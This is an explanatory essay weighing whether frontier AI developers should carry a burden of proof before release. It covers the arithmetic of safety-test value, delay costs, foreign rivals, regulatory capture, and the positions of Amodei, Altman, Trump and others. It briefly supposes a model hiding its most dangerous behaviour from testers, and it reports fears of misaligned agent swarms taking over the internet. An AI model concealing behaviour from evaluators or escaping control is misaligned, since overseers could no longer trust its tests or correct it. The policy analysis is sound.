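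The calculation leaves out false alarms. If the test wrongly flags 10% of sound models and each mistake costs another $3 billion in delay, false alarms cost about $0.29 billion on average. The 60% test then saves only $0.91 billion and is no longer worth running.

A larger problem is that nobody knows what share of faults the tests catch. The developer could plant 20 faults and see how many its testers find. If they find ten, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 73%, which puts the harm prevented between $0.54 billion and $1.46 billion. The experiment therefore wouldn't establish whether the test was worth a $1 billion delay. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones.

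Tests may also miss the worst faults. Suppose half of the 2% risk comes from faults that would cause $20 billion of harm and half from faults that would cause $180 billion. The average is still $100 billion. A test that catches every smaller fault but only 20% of the larger ones catches 60% of faults overall, yet prevents only $0.56 billion of expected harm. A model that hid its most dangerous behaviour from testers would produce this pattern.

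Weighing the cost of delay against the harm prevented is even harder when the harm is irreversible. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's output for a year, and a test has a 50% chance of preventing it. If the catastrophe has a one in 100,000 chance of happening, the test saves an expected $0.5 billion and isn't worth a $1 billion delay. If the chance is one in 10,000, the test saves an expected $5 billion and is clearly worth the delay. No existing test can tell those two probabilities apart, so the decision depends on a guess. Measuring the loss in dollars also implies that a richer world could make up for it later, which isn't true of human extinction.

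One response is to cap the acceptable chance of catastrophe instead of relying on averages. A cap also makes sense because a developer can release a delayed model later but can't take back published weights. But a strict enough cap would block every capable model, and delay also causes irreversible harm, such as the deaths of people who needed a treatment sooner.

Release will usually make more financial sense for the developer than for society. If bankruptcy limits the developer's losses to $30 billion, the 60% test saves it only $0.36 billion. If it also bears half the cost of delay, the test costs it $0.5 billion, so it would rationally skip the test even though testing would leave society as a whole $0.2 billion better off.

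### Can anyone prove a general-purpose system safe?

Semafor reports that few people expect anyone to be able to truly certify an AI model as "safe", because people use the technology in every industry. No developer could comply with a law that required proof of safety.

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former member of Trump's White House staff, describes how in June 2026 the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. He argues that the government had created a de facto licensing system, and that not even the administration knew what a company had to do to get a licence. He expected officials to refuse every time because they had no standard to apply.

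The best reply is that a developer only has to show that the chance of certain named harms is acceptably low for a particular use, not that nothing can go wrong. Amodei's June proposal limits the government's power to four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. This makes the task much smaller, but someone still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The standard should also be public because, as Semafor notes, secret tests for medicines or cars would inspire little confidence.

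Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He also raises the Collingridge dilemma: people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He warns that if a policy fixes a rigid list of requirements, 95% of the effort may go to the ones that matter very little, while the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. Anthropic has had this problem with its own policy. Legislators could impose the general duty and let an agency update the tests, which would also help address the complaint in Lawfare that many bills treat AI as a static technology.

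The inadequacy of safety tests, which opponents of licensing cite, can also support a stricter rule. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case approval will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", and they see the inadequacy of the tests as a reason to stop dangerous development. Weak tests therefore favour release only if one has already decided that release is the default.

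### Who loses by waiting

Delaying release also harms people, though nobody can identify most of them. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei cites this to explain why he also feels urgency about building AI.

For medicines, however, reviewing a model is a small part of the delay. Amodei says a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline. A 60-day review of the model that helped discover the drug would add about 2% to that. Delays could accumulate if each model helped build the next. Five reviews in a row, for example, would add 300 days. But patients would probably gain more from the faster drug approvals Amodei proposes than from skipping the model's review.

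The argument is stronger in cybersecurity. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) cites Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, as saying that the time between breaking into an organisation and extracting its most valuable data has shrunk from days to minutes. Defenders who have to wait two months for a better model may suffer attacks it could have stopped.

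Developers can give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This helps the organisations they choose but does little for a small hospital that isn't on the list. Hyperdimensional argues that both the economic and the defensive benefits of AI depend on broad distribution, and raises the concern that early access would go to groups that already have economic and political power. A review with a fixed deadline would limit these drawbacks better than an indefinite trial with selected partners.

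Delay also costs developers money. According to Hyperdimensional, they recoup a significant part of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. This is a reason to make reviews fast and predictable, but it doesn't show that the public should bear the risk. Drug companies also lose sales when trials use up part of a patent's term, and they still have to run the trials.

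### Rivals and open-weight models outside the rule

An American rule wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model with the same abilities. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article on a conservative commentary site, cites Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out on 4 November and ranks 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. Chinese open-weight models can also be up to 30 times cheaper. If the best open models trail by about four months, an American model that spends two months in review would lose half its lead before going on sale.

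A country can apply the rule to anyone who sells a model there, wherever the developer is based, as the EU does with its own rules. This would not stop people from downloading models released elsewhere. A review could still give defenders time to prepare before the same ability spreads, but they gain less time as other developers catch up.

The Common Dreams essayist treats the rest as a collective-action problem, which countries solve through agreements and inspection. He cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and argues that an agreement on frontier AI would be fairly easy to verify, because the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories and training requires huge data centres. Such an agreement seems a long way off. After his September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Chinese officials dismissed Amodei's September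 call for a slowdown as fearmongering, according to Hot Air, although China's safety framework warns that AI may speed up its own development.

*Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) argues that stopping the development of superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. That is an argument against a worldwide ban, but requiring evidence of safety from the few companies at the frontier is far easier to enforce, and it would reduce the risk from their own models even if nobody else joined in.

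### Who gains from an approval rule

Hot Air claims that Amodei's plan would shield the leading American companies from competition and push foreign models out of the market. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) also warn that without start-ups, large incumbents will control the market. They mainly propose punishing harmful uses of AI, but they also call for protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks. Their firm profits if start-ups face fewer rules, and Anthropic may also profit from tighter rules on its rivals.

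The burden on smaller firms depends largely on the threshold. A critic quoted by Hot Air points out that sample legislation from Anthropic set it at 10^25 operations, about 1% of what today's frontier models use. The draft described in October also covered only companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, which would exempt nearly all start-ups. Such a rule could still discourage a well-funded newcomer from challenging the leaders.

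Hot Air also claims that the outside evaluators aren't independent of Anthropic in practice. It offers little evidence that Anthropic controls them, and METR has publicly criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's partnership with Faculty's owner is a better reason for concern about independence.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI makes nearly the opposite accusation. He says Anthropic's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill, the October draft, which contained none of the strong measures in Amodei's essay. He predicts that the company will keep opposing strict laws. If he is right, it is hard to argue that Anthropic is using strict rules to hold back competitors. But a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws could still protect every large developer, including Anthropic.

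The danger of political favouritism is easier to demonstrate. When officials can withhold permission without a published standard, companies have a reason to please them. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. Amodei asks for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the Common Dreams essayist warns that an administration could use licences to extract favours such as unrestricted military access to models. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce the danger. The June restrictions show that officials can impose approval informally even when the law doesn't require it.

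### Faults that appear only in use

Hyperdimensional argues that "you cannot purely think your way to safety." The author thought some of Fable's restrictions were too tight, but expected that Anthropic could have loosened them safely after seeing how large numbers of people used the model. Anthropic lost that evidence when the government withdrew the model.

Staged release addresses this objection when faults can be reversed. The objection is weaker when a single failure could be catastrophic, because the rule is meant to prevent us from having to learn from such a failure.

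Some critics would rely on the courts instead. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes a federal law under which developers disclose their safety practices and people who are harmed seek redress through ordinary liability law. Liability works for faults that injure a few people at a time, because each lawsuit gives developers a reason to fix the cause, but it fails when the harm is too large for anyone to compensate. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and thezvi agrees that liability alone is not enough.

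### Where the main parties stand

Amodei's position became stricter over 2026. In June he wanted the government to be able to block a release after third-party tests. By September he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He dismissed the calls for a pause in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use it well.

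In his November essay, he proposes applying the burden of proof earlier, by requiring developers to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards for each one, and it could block a model that lacked the required safeguards even if the model posed no imminent danger. This is close to making developers wait by default until they have shown that a model is safe.

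Amodei also proposes a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic's current voluntary period is 14 days. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers the proposed wait too short and says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

In an essay published a few hours after Amodei's, Altman and Brockman call for evolving limits on how far AI can surpass people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They also say that progress past each capability threshold should "require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and because it covers progress in general, it could apply before release.

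They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely words, and lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had set out the basis of the proposal on 22 November, A News reports. He admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

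The essay doesn't give a number for the first threshold, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. The 2023 proposal by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever was firmer on compliance because it included an agency to inspect systems, require audits and enforce security standards, as The Decoder reported at the time. Altman calls the new proposal "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Until someone supplies them, a company could accept the principle and still decide for itself that its safeguards were sufficient.

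The Trump administration opposes a general duty to obtain approval before release, but it has intervened in particular releases. In July 2025 Trump said AI needed rules "more brilliant than even the technology itself" and warned against foolish ones. thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* recounts that in May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an order on voluntary testing because he feared it would be too burdensome, then signed it with one change. The restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 followed within weeks. The administration seems to want the freedom to stop a model without having to review every one.

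Mark Zuckerberg is closer to leaving release decisions to each company. In September, ETV Bharat reported that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a developer can postpone a release without a rule requiring it, but it gives the public no way to insist on another delay.

Supporters of public licensing reject that discretion. The essayist on Common Dreams wants Congress to require a federal licence before shares in a frontier developer can be sold, along with independent evaluation before deployment and insurance proportionate to the possible harm. The authorities could pause training or deployment regardless of the company's computing contracts, and executives who certified a model as safe without due care would be personally liable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie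 Sanders want to go further and permanently ban superintelligent AI. According to Common Dreams, Sanders compares merely slowing down to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff.

### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

Some of these disputes are about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is, how many faults tests catch, how quickly Chinese developers would catch up and how much would be lost in a month's delay. Yoon and Amodei both oppose full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people in the loop, so their disagreement over the waiting period is largely a factual one about how long developers need to keep control.

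Others are about how much risk is acceptable and who may impose it on whom. Two people could agree on every number in the worked example and both want the 60% test. Once the model had passed, one might accept the remaining 0.8% chance of a $100 billion loss while the other refused. Better tests could reduce that chance, but they can't establish how low it has to be.

Disagreements about predictions are easy to confuse with disagreements about values. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%, a figure that a Common Dreams essayist uses to argue for licensing before Anthropic sells shares. Amodei continues to build AI partly because he thinks that careful choices can make the risk very small and that authoritarian states would otherwise build it first. Evidence could count against those predictions, but his belief that the benefits justify accepting some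 risk on everyone's behalf is a value judgement.

thezvi wants Amodei to answer a question from the writer Scott Alexander that would help to separate them: would he favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part? If he would, his objection to a pause is mainly a prediction that others wouldn't comply. If he wouldn't, he must think that developers can make AI safe enough without one, or that its benefits are worth the risk that remains.
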